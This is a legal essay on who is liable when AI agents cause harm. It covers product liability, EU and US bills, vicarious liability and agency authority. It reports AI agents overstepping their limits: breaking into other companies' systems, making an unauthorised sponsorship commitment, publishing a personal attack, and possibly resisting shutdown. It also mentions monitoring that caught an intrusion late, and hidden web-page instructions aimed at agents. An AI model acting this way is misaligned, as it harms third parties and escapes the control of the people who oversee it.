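American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The manufacturer is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care. This rule rarely helps victims of faulty software, because every copy is the same. A victim could argue that an AI agent that disobeys has a manufacturing defect, because the developer intended it to obey. The developer would reply that the agent was running exactly the model it had trained, and that a flaw in every copy is a design flaw. Most judges would probably agree with the developer. If they didn't, developers would be strictly liable for harm from almost every case of misaligned behaviour.

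A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a foreseeable risk that reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced. The developer of Abungu's home-automation agent, which turns on a stove while the resident is asleep, could have warned customers that this might happen. But a sleeping resident cannot act on a warning, and the neighbours never received one. Courts also generally do not accept a warning in place of a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have used.

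Most claims about AI agents will therefore concern the third kind of defect, a design defect, which affects the whole product line. Courts use two tests for design defects, and states differ on which one applies.

Under the consumer expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The stove agent clearly fails this test. So, arguably, would OpenAI's Operator, an early AI agent that bought eggs for $31.43 with a journalist's money in February 2025. According to Haykel, OpenAI had built in a safeguard that should have stopped it from paying without permission. (The journalist's loss was only financial, so product liability would not have covered it anyway.)

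The consumer expectations test works less well for unfamiliar technology. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. The court found that how a car's parts should behave in a collision was too technical a question. Whether an AI agent should have resisted a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could also be too technical. Consumers' expectations can also fall. If everyone knows that AI agents sometimes spend money without asking, a developer can argue that customers expected it.

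Under the risk–utility test, the court compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. The *Restatement* and many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. An alternative is usually reasonable if

extra cost + lost usefulness < expected harm prevented

Suppose a million households use the stove agent and it causes six fires a year, with an average loss of $500,000 per fire. Asking the resident to confirm on a phone before any appliance heats up would prevent five of those fires, or $2.5 million of harm a year. If this step costs the developer and its customers $800,000 a year, including inconvenience, the design without the step is defective.

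This is essentially the Hand formula applied to a design rather than to conduct, and it has the same gap. The household that suffers the one remaining fire has no claim if preventing it would have cost more than $500,000. The liability is called strict, but the court still asks which precautions were worth their cost. Courts that consider only foreseeable risks bring back another part of the negligence inquiry.

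Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show which employee made a mistake, and can sometimes sue a retailer that had nothing to do with the design. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This could greatly help a claimant suing an AI developer, because the developer has the test results and knows what alternatives it considered.

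Elsewhere the claimant usually needs an expert to describe the alternative. This is manageable if the alternative is a spending limit or a request for confirmation. It is much harder if the fault lies in the model's training, because proving that different training would have prevented the accident could require training another model. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" for this reason. That overstates the difficulty in cases about permissions and safeguards, but it is nearly right for cases about training.

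### The European Union's new rules

European Union Directive 2024/2853 explicitly classes software as a product, whether customers download it or use it online, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It replaces a product liability law from 1985 and applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. English law still follows the 1985 model, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 refers to "goods", which may not include software sold by itself.

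Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A developer also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

Victims get the most help with proof. Suppose the stove agent burns down a family's house in Belgium. Under Article 9, if the family produces enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence such as the agent's logs. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the agent failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this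 kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the fire.

Once the family proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, the family needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the fire, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions, but it would have to explain its own system to do so. An American claimant who could not find the root cause of a malfunction would generally need a judge willing to draw an inference.

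Liability under the Directive is not completely strict, because a developer can escape it by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict this defence. It is harder to establish than reasonable care, because the developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, but it could apply when an AI agent behaves in a way that surprises the whole field. As with foreseeability in negligence, the outcome could depend heavily on how broadly a court describes the defect.

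The Directive also excludes many of the losses that AI agents are most likely to cause. Only human beings can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss or corruption of data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for work or for data used for professional purposes. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability by themselves. Neither Hugging Face nor the customer who lost a place in a fitness class could claim under these rules.

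The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of those losses. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, and it included a presumption of causation and a right to obtain evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside Directive 2024/2853 therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules of fault and proof.

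### Is advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

A company that uses explosives to demolish a building has to pay for damage to the house next door, even if it was careful. The victim does not need to prove that a product was defective or that anyone sold one. This strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, which the *Restatement (Third)* defines as those that are not in common usage and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Driving kills many more people than blasting, but it is too common to qualify.

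Gabriel Weil argues that courts should apply this rule to the training and deployment of advanced AI. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system will behave safely, so a serious risk remains even after a developer takes every reasonable precaution. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so the activity is not in common usage, even though using AI is. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil presents liability as a way to govern AI that needs no new legislation and grows with the danger a company creates. Weil accepts that treating software development as abnormally dangerous would significantly extend the law, but considers it consistent with the reasons for the rule.

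The argument depends on how much danger a judge believes would remain. A judge who accepts that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people has good reason to agree with Weil, unlike one who regards that as speculation. The incidents of July 2026 could support either view, because they show that experienced developers can lose control of AI agents but also that ordinary precautions might have prevented it. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that had shipped it, because careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. Anthropic, which called its own incidents closer to an operational failure, could make the same argument.

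Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on a useful technology, which raises a further objection, that the rule would deter valuable work. A developer whose product earns more than the harm it causes could still pay for the harm and carry on, because strict liability does not prohibit anything. But developers do not receive all the benefits of their work. If an AI agent helps to discover a drug, patients benefit by much more than the developer earns, and a developer that has to pay for all the harm may abandon a project that was worth pursuing. Governments could address this with subsidies, which would spread the cost across taxpayers instead of leaving it with the people injured.

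Uninsurable losses are harder to deal with. A catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns or any insurer would cover, so the threat of having to pay for all of it means little. Weil's answer is to award punitive damages, which are additional to compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The extra award would be roughly

D = (p × U) ÷ q

Here U is the uninsurable loss, p is the probability that the developer's conduct would cause it, and q is the probability of a smaller accident that leads to a successful claim. In a hypothetical example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $100 million. If the chance of such a smaller accident is 1 in 100, the award would have to be $10 billion for the developer to take the whole risk into account in advance.

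The proposal is a logical solution to the incentive problem, but courts could not adopt it without major changes to the law. Most states permit punitive damages only for malicious, reckless or similarly bad conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also indicated that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The award in the example would be a hundred times the compensation if the smaller accident had caused $100 million of damage. Courts would also need estimates of p, which even specialists disagree about.

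In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a model bill that would enact a narrower version of the rule. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Deployers and users would be exempt.

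The bill's thresholds would make strict liability depend on how much harm occurred, which is odd because courts normally decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous from the risk it creates. If 100 people were killed, their families could recover without proving a defect, but if the same conduct by the developer led to 99 deaths and no other damage on that scale, every family would have to prove negligence or a defect.

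### The proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, on 29 September 2025, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It would make every AI system a product under federal law, but states could still give victims stronger protection. Legislators in Illinois, New York and other states have proposed similar laws, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*

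Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* would make developers liable on four grounds. Two require proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care, either in its design or in its warnings. In a design claim, the victim must also identify a reasonable alternative design unless the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could, however, infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The third ground covers broken promises about the product. Under the fourth, a developer would be liable for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" even if it had "exercised all possible care". The bill does not define that condition, and if judges interpreted it by weighing risks against benefits, they would bring back much of the negligence inquiry.

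Bexis (2025), who writes for a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device companies, points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. The omission matters because the bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a victim could not easily argue that a disobedient AI agent had departed from its design. Bexis also objects that the bill's findings attribute teenagers' deaths to chatbots when, at the time of writing, no court had found a chatbot company liable. Congress often legislates before courts have ruled, so this is a reason for caution more than an argument against the bill.

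The bill's definition of harm would help victims most, because it includes financial and reputational injury and so would avoid the economic loss rule. Contract terms that unreasonably limit the developer's liability would be unenforceable. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it, and would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, the Act would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment if the victim sued afterwards.

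The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is at an earlier stage. Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to the Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm their AI agents cause, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A developer could not avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care. Under the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, a victim who cannot show carelessness has to prove a defect, which may require most of the same evidence.

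The Trump administration has not chosen between these approaches. On 9 October its AI task force told companies to take "swift, decisive action to remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models, as Eastland reported. Taken literally, that is a demand for strict liability, but a task force statement does not give victims a claim they can bring in court.

Hugging Face would benefit more from Trahan's approach than from the AI LEAD Act. The Act's headings mention harm to businesses, but it lists only individuals and classes of individuals as private claimants, so a company might have to wait for an attorney general to sue. Its tests for design defects and dangerous conditions also apply at the time of "sale or distribution", and OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the AI agents it was testing.

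## Can a company answer for an AI agent as an employer answers for an employee?

If a delivery driver carelessly runs over a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer, even if the employer hired, trained and supervised the driver carefully. Lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It would suit many victims of AI agents because they would not have to prove that the company was careless or that it sold a product. OpenAI, for example, had not sold the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems, but it had put them to work.

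Courts have not settled whether the rule that makes employers liable for their employees can cover AI agents, so legal scholars have done most of the arguing so far. They disagree about whether software can commit a tort at all, when an agent's actions fall outside its job, and which of several companies would be the employer.

### When employers are liable

To hold an employer liable, the victim has to prove that someone committed a tort, that this person was the defendant's employee, and that the tort fell within the scope of the employment. The employee remains liable too, so the victim can sue either or both.

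Whether a worker is an employee depends mainly on control. An employer can decide how the work is done as well as what it should achieve, while a business that hires an independent contractor specifies the result and leaves the method to the contractor. Courts also look at who supplies the equipment, whether the worker can hire helpers, and who stands to make a profit or a loss. A business is generally not liable for an independent contractor's torts, but it may be if the work is especially dangerous.

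An employee who does the job badly or disobeys an instruction can still be acting within the scope of employment. Courts traditionally distinguish a "detour", a minor departure from the job, from a "frolic", in which the employee abandons the job for purposes of their own. A driver who stops for lunch between deliveries is on a detour, but one who takes the van away for the weekend is on a frolic, and the employer is not liable for an accident on that trip.

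Some courts ask instead whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the business, as Huberman explains in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021). In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard sailor turned wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, and his ship fell against the dock and damaged it. His act did not benefit the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because crews regularly crossed the dock drunk. The government would not have been liable if he had damaged something in the street on his way back to the ship.

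The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999). A residential care home had given an employee a parent's authority over children, and he sexually abused them. The court held the home liable because the job had significantly increased the risk of abuse. In a companion case, *Jacobi v. Griffiths*, the court did not hold a children's club liable for abuse by its program director, because the club ran group activities in public and the director had lured children to his home.

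Courts and scholars usually give these reasons for making employers pay for harm their employees cause. An employer can choose, train and supervise its workers, and will do so more carefully if their mistakes cost it money. It takes the profits of the business, so it should also bear the losses. It usually has more money than its employees, and can buy insurance and pass the cost on to customers. These reasons apply just as well to a company that replaces some of its staff with AI agents. But the Supreme Court of Canada warned in *Bazley* that holding an employer liable when it has no connection to the risk would make it an involuntary insurer.

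### The argument for extending the rule

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares an AI system to a worker who has no money. Suing either is pointless, so Lior argues that the law should hold liable the person or company in charge, whom Lior calls the principal. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while a bystander can do little to avoid being hurt. Lior also considers comparisons with products, animals, slaves and "electronic persons", and argues that under each one a human must still be responsible, because the entity itself cannot be.

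The *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, published in 1958, lists criteria for identifying a "servant", the older word for an employee. Lior finds that AI meets most of them, because its principal chooses its assignments, directs its work and uses it for tasks that match its particular skills. This argument was more convincing in 2020, when most AI systems did one narrow job. An AI agent in 2026 may work for hours towards a loosely stated goal and choose its own methods, which makes it look more like a contractor. But whoever runs it can usually interrupt, restrict or replace it at any moment, and courts generally care about the right to control a worker, whether or not the employer uses that right.

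Lior admits that there is "something inherently false" about the comparison, since AI systems are not real servants, and says its main value is to justify strict liability. A legislature could impose strict liability without mentioning servants. Lior answers that analogies help judges who are not experts in a technology to reason about it with familiar tools.

Respondeat superior would not impose liability quite as broadly as Lior wants. It makes the employer strictly liable, but only if the employee committed a tort, which in accident cases usually means that the employee was careless. If the delivery driver was driving carefully and the cyclist swerved into the van, neither the driver nor the employer is liable. A court that applied the same rule to an AI agent would need a way to tell the agent's wrongful acts from its blameless ones.

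Huberman accepts this limit and, in an article in the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal*, tries to work within it by proposing that courts treat autonomous machines as "pure legal agents", an idea from the scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White. A machine's acts could make its deployer liable, but the machine would have no rights, duties or property of its own. The victim could therefore sue only the deployer, whereas in an ordinary employment case they could sue both the employer and the employee. The deployer also could not recover any of the money from the machine.

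Huberman is trying to remove an inconsistency. A person who does a job carelessly and injures a stranger is liable, but may not be if they reasonably hand the job to a machine that makes the same mistake. A business cannot escape liability by handing the job to a human employee. Huberman writes about machines with physical bodies, such as driverless cars and surgical robots, but the same inconsistency arises when a company hands office work to software.

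One objection is that an agency relationship normally begins when two people agree to it, and the agent then owes the principal duties such as loyalty. A machine cannot agree to anything. Huberman replies that the law requires consent and loyalty because human agents have interests of their own, which machines lack. That seems right for claims by injured outsiders. If a company's driver injures a cyclist, the cyclist's claim against the company does not depend on whether the driver was loyal to it.

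### Can software commit a tort?

The most serious legal obstacle is that only legal persons owe duties, so an AI agent has none to breach. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) likewise says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, an AI agent is more like a delivery van than its driver. A company is liable if it uses or maintains the van carelessly, but the van cannot commit a tort for which the company must answer.

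Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that the *Restatement* qualifies this statement with the words "at present". The *Restatement* also cites only one article in support and leaves out earlier scholars who disagreed. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer, for example, argues that agency law has always dealt with agents who use their own judgement and sometimes defy their instructions. Others, including Anthony Bellia and Shawn Bayern, think agency law would only complicate matters. A court is free to depart from the *Restatement*, but a trial judge would probably want a good reason.

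Huberman's reason is that negligence law asks whether the defendant behaved as a reasonable person would have, so a driver who honestly did their best can still be negligent. A court could ask the same question about a driverless car that runs a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, without deciding whether the car has beliefs or intentions. If a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and stopped, the car's conduct was negligent and the deployer has to pay.

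Huberman borrows an example from Ryan Abbott, another legal scholar. A crane operator misjudges where to put down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by. The court asks whether a human operator was careless, but if the operator is a computer, it has to look for a defect in a product, even though the mistake and the injury are the same. Abbott would have the court ask whether the computer acted reasonably, as it does for a human, so that the victim would not have to pay experts to search for a flaw in the software.

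The approach would also help some victims who have no claim under the rules for negligence and design defects. In the earlier example of the stove agent, the developer did not have to prevent the one remaining fire a year because that would have cost too much. Suppose this fire spreads to a neighbor's house. A human housekeeper who turned on a stove and left it unattended while everyone slept would be careless. If the law judged the AI agent by the same standard, the neighbor could recover from whoever counted as its employer, even though nobody had skipped a worthwhile precaution.

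Comparing an AI agent with a human is harder when no human does the same job. If an AI agent reviews ten thousand contracts in an afternoon, it is unclear what a reasonable person working at that speed would have noticed. A human standard could also be too lenient on a system that can easily avoid accidents no person could. Under the *Restatement*, agents with special skills are expected to use them, and Kolt considers applying this to AI agents built for a particular field. Kolt worries that large developers would then avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to smaller companies that might do it less safely.

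An objective standard is also much less helpful for torts that depend on what the defendant intended, such as fraud. Hugging Face would run into this problem if it argued that OpenAI's agents had deliberately broken into its computers. It would have a stronger case if it argued that a reasonable person doing the agents' job would have checked whose computers they were using.

### Employees can be deterred

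Employees usually have reasons to be careful, since they want to keep their jobs and may have to pay compensation or go to prison if they hurt someone. Kolt finds that the usual ways of controlling human agents all work poorly on AI agents.

Financial incentives work on employees because people want money. An AI agent pursues whatever its training and instructions lead it to pursue, so a bonus would not motivate it. A developer could try to build an agent that sought money for itself, but that would create a conflict of interest between the agent and the person it works for. Kolt adds that many failures result from incompetence rather than disloyalty. If an agent gives a customer wrong information because the question was unfamiliar, a reward would not improve its answer.

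Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can do far more than a person can check. A company could use other AI systems to monitor them, but those systems might fail in the same ways. OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert ten days after the intrusion at Modal.

Penalties have little effect on an AI agent either, because by default it does not value money, freedom or its reputation. The company can shut the agent down, which is roughly like dismissing an employee, but this may be expensive if the business depends on it. Kolt also notes that some agents might be able to resist being shut down.

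In *Agents Aren't Agents*, Cheong and colleagues compare how a human and an AI estate agent would respond to a seller who tells them to describe a house with a crack in it as well maintained. A human agent would probably refuse, for fear of losing their license or being sued, but an AI agent without safeguards would write the false description.

None of this is a very strong reason to reject respondeat superior, because the rule works mainly by putting pressure on employers. Most employees could not pay for a serious accident anyway. A company that expects to pay for its AI agent's mistakes can choose a better agent, limit what the agent can do or stop using it. One reason to hold the company liable is that it has to take more care than an employer of humans, because it cannot rely on a worker's fear of the consequences.

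Cheong and colleagues doubt that liability will always have this effect. A company might respond by discarding its logs, or by splitting its operations among several businesses and countries to make blame harder to assign. Even a company that tried to make its agents safer might not know how, since researchers still do not understand many of the ways these models fail.

They also warn that the vocabulary of agency law could mislead users, who may assume that a system called their "agent" owes them the same loyalty as a lawyer or an estate agent. But the developer's instructions generally override the user's, and companies can use their terms of service to reduce any duties they might owe. This is a good reason not to apply all of agency law to AI systems, but it matters less to an injured stranger, who has agreed to no terms and wants compensation.

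### When an AI agent departs from its task

In 2000 the law professor Margaret Jane Radin wrote that a computer, outside science fiction, "will not embark on a frolic of its own". Kolt quotes the remark as a product of its time. AI agents now depart from their tasks often enough for lawyers to ask whether the frolic rule applies to them. If it does, a deployer may find it easier to avoid liability the more strangely its agent behaves.

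Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sorts cases by how the system's actions relate to the person's plan. When someone uses AI as a pure tool and controls each step, ordinary product law applies. In a collaboration, a person may set a goal and leave the AI agent to choose the means, or may act on the AI's advice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an example of acting on advice, lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yao compares them to professionals who rely on a consultant and have a duty to check the consultant's work. In "autonomous drift", which Yao also calls a "computational frolic", the system replaces the person's goal with one that nobody gave it.

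A court would examine the agent's logs to tell collaboration from drift. A harmful step is part of the collaboration if a chain of smaller goals and actions connects it to what the user asked for, even if the user never authorised that step. Otherwise, the agent has drifted. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logs and failed to keep them properly.

Yao's main example of collaboration comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

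Yao does not regard this as a frolic, because the sponsorship was a way of getting Heyneman into Davos. The closest comparison is with an independent contractor, since Heyneman set the goal and the agent chose the method. He should therefore not be liable for the method unless he controlled it or knowingly approved it. The developer, deployer or tool provider might be liable if it let the agent make large commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to spend, he would share the blame. (Whether the organisers could enforce the deal is a separate question of contractual authority.)

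Requiring confirmation is sensible, but the comparison with a contractor has a gap. A business that hires a contractor can avoid liability partly because the victim can sue the contractor, who owes duties and often has insurance. An AI agent has neither. Yao shifts the liability to the company that built or supplied the agent, but the contractor rule does not. The claimant would need another ground, such as negligence or product liability, and would face the usual difficulties of proving it. Heyneman's loss was purely financial, so product liability would probably not cover it.

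The frolic comparison has a similar problem. Yao's example, based on the allegations in *Garcia*, is a companion chatbot that gradually starts to encourage self-harm without being instructed to. Yao reasons that the chatbot is on a frolic, so the user is not liable for what it does and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. But the user is the victim in this example, and nobody was trying to hold the user liable. The claim against the developer would be just as strong without the frolic rule. If an AI agent injured a stranger, the rule could leave the stranger worse off, because it would release the deployer and require the stranger to prove a defect.

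Cheong and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion. When courts find that an employee acted outside the scope of the job, the reason is usually a personal motive or a human failing such as drunkenness, which AI agents hardly ever have. They therefore consider respondeat superior a poor fit, and think it more natural to treat every deviation by an agent as part of its job and hold the provider fully responsible. This would protect victims well, but it would make providers liable for more than employers are, because an employer can at least argue that the employee acted outside the scope of the job.

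Huberman takes a middle position. The deployer would be liable for the characteristic risks of the task, as the government was in *Bushey*, even if the deployer had forbidden what the machine did. If a driverless car misjudges a turn, the error is clearly within the task. Huberman is less sure about a car that experiments with saving energy, starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery and kills someone with carbon monoxide.

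This legal test has the best support in existing cases, and it would favor the victims in most of the incidents described so far. The AI agent that allegedly broke into a fitness studio's reservation system was trying to get its user into a class, as he had asked. OpenAI had told its agents to break into software and had reduced their safeguards, so a break-in at the wrong company was a characteristic risk of the work. Even a court that considered motive would have trouble finding a frolic, because the agents were still looking for the answers to the test.

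AB 316 might also prevent a California deployer from arguing that its agent was on a frolic, because that argument closely resembles the(barred) defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The deployer could reply that the claimant must prove the agent acted within the scope of employment, so disputing this is not a defense.

### Who would the employer be?

A human employee usually has one employer, but an AI agent may take instructions from the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, the business that deployed it and the user. Lior suggests that a court could identify the principal by asking either who gave the AI system the task or who was best able to monitor, supervise and guide it. In the fitness class case, the man gave the task, but the developer was much better able to stop its agent from breaking into other people's systems.

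Huberman sees arguments for holding either the user or the company that distributes the machine responsible. The machine pursues the user's goals, but its designers determined how it would behave. Huberman leaves the choice to policymakers. That is a large question to leave open, because the answer determines whether the victim has a claim against an individual or a technology company.

When a business uses an AI agent to serve the public, the deployer is the natural employer because it chooses the agent's job, makes money from it and can insure against mistakes. The person who types the instruction is not always the one giving orders in the legal sense. Cheong and colleagues imagine a traveler who tells Alaska Airlines' AI agent to find a flight for under $300. The agent does what the traveler wants, but it works for the airline, and the traveler is a customer.

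The choice is harder when the user is a private individual. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on them after they rejected its code. The user had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about its work, and reportedly did not read the post before the agent published it. Yao would ask how much freedom the user knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. Yao would also consider placing most of the liability on the developer or deployer.

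Under respondeat superior, none of that would matter if the person running the agent were its employer. Blogging was part of the agent's job, so that person would have to pay for a defamatory post even if nothing had gone wrong before. That might seem harsh on someone experimenting with software at home, with no customers to share the cost and no practical way to inspect the model. It might not help the victim much either, because private individuals often cannot pay large awards.

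Choosing the employer by asking who had control could also let companies avoid liability by failing to control their AI agents, as the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out in a passage Kolt quotes. Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. This test would often make the developer liable when the fault lies in the model, and the deployer liable when it gave the agent too much access. It allocates losses better than control alone, but it is a new rule and would need the support of a legislature or a court willing to make new law.

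Courts have some experience with workers who answer to two companies. If an agency lends a nurse to a hospital and the nurse injures a patient, the court asks which of them controlled the work that went wrong, and in some states both can be liable. A court could treat an AI agent's developer and deployer the same way. The victim could start by suing both, and the two companies could argue about who should pay.

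In a claim by Hugging Face, OpenAI would clearly be the employer, because it built the agents, ran them and gave them their instructions. Establishing a tort would be harder. An employer is vicariously liable only for what its employee would be liable for, so the economic loss rule would still apply. If a court held that careless agents had caused Hugging Face only financial loss, the claim would fail for the same reason as a claim that OpenAI itself had been careless.

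## When do an agent's statements and contracts count as its deployer's own?

Respondeat superior can make a company pay for an employee's tort even if the company had forbidden the act. Contract law gives the company more control, because a deal made in its name generally binds it only if the person who made the deal had authority to do so, or appeared to. When Sebastian Heyneman's AI agent committed him to the Davos sponsorship, the organisers' right to the money depended on authority, not on whether anyone had been careless.

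### Actual and apparent authority

A legal agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. This includes steps the job requires even if nobody mentioned them. For example, an employee whose job is to stock a warehouse can arrange deliveries.

Apparent authority depends on what the other side reasonably believes, and that belief must come from something the principal said or did. If a company gives someone the title of purchasing manager, suppliers can assume they may place ordinary orders. A private memo limiting the manager to $5,000 does not protect the company against a supplier who never saw it. A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, for example by keeping the goods.

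Actual authority is awkward to apply to an AI agent because it depends on the agent's beliefs. A court could ask instead what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions. Apparent authority is easier to apply because it depends only on the principal's conduct and the other side's beliefs. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit expect courts to ask whether the deployer authorised what the system did. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *AI and Liability* (2026), arguing that an AI agent should bind its deployer just as a human agent would, because otherwise companies would have a reason to replace staff with software whose promises they could disown.

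A human assistant asked to get Heyneman into Davos would probably have checked with him before promising so much money, which suggests that his AI agent had no actual authority to promise it. He had let the agent negotiate for him, so the organisers could reasonably have thought it could arrange his visit. It is less clear that he did anything to suggest it could buy a sponsorship, and an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority.

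### Contracts without human review

US law also has a simpler rule that predates modern AI. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law from the Uniform Law Commission that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that people use to start or respond to transactions without reviewing each one. Under *Automated transaction*, the West Virginia Legislature's version of section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program can also form a contract with a person who knows, or has reason to know, that clicking a button will complete the purchase.

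UETA prevents a deployer from escaping a contract just because no human agreed to it. According to the drafters' comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. English courts reached a similar result in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), where a driver made a contract with a car park through its ticket machine. The Solicitors Journal cites the case as an early example of a machine creating rights between the people who deal through it.

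The drafters described an electronic agent as a tool, but they anticipated programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. Section 14 provides that a contract may be formed, but it does not settle whether every deal an AI agent makes binds its deployer, and it leaves much of the rest to ordinary contract law.

Section 10 protects people who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose a shopper types 100 instead of 10 while ordering mugs from a retailer's AI agent, and the agent gives no chance to correct the order. The shopper can cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the mugs unused. The retailer cannot remove this right in its terms.

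The rule covers errors "made by the individual", so it probably does not help if the shopper's own AI agent orders 100 mugs by mistake. The shopper could argue that a tool's error is its user's error. If that argument failed, the shopper would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is much less generous.

### Unwise deals and unauthorised ones

Suppose a company tells its AI agent to buy office chairs for no more than $10,000, and the agent agrees to pay $9,000 for chairs worth $5,000. The company still has to pay, because the purchase was within the agent's authority and courts do not normally release buyers from a contract just because they agreed to pay too much.

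If the agent agrees to pay $14,000, it has exceeded its actual authority. A seller who knew about the limit cannot enforce the deal, but one who did not know can enforce it if the company made the agent appear to have authority, perhaps by paying for similar orders in the past. The company then bears the loss.

A human agent who exceeded the limit could be liable to the company for disobeying it, or to the seller for claiming authority the agent did not have. An AI agent cannot pay either of them, so the company or the seller has to bear the loss unless it can recover the money from the developer, whose terms may exclude such a claim.

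An agent's apparent authority binds its deployer only if the other party reasonably believed the agent had that authority. In December 2023 a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealer had put the chatbot there to talk to customers, but nobody could reasonably have believed that it had authority to sell a car at that price. A seller who hides instructions in a web page to make AI agents pay more also could not reasonably believe that the agents had authority to pay the higher price.

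A user also cannot give an agent permission that only someone else can grant. PYMNTS reports that in March 2026 a federal court provisionally blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had asked it to, but Amazon had not agreed. The case then went to an appeals court.

Treating an AI agent as a tool could be worse for its deployer than treating it as a legal agent. If the AI agent is a tool, the chair seller received an order from the company's own system, and the $10,000 limit was internal to the company. The company would then probably have to show that the order was a mistake the law allows it to undo.

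### Whose knowledge counts?

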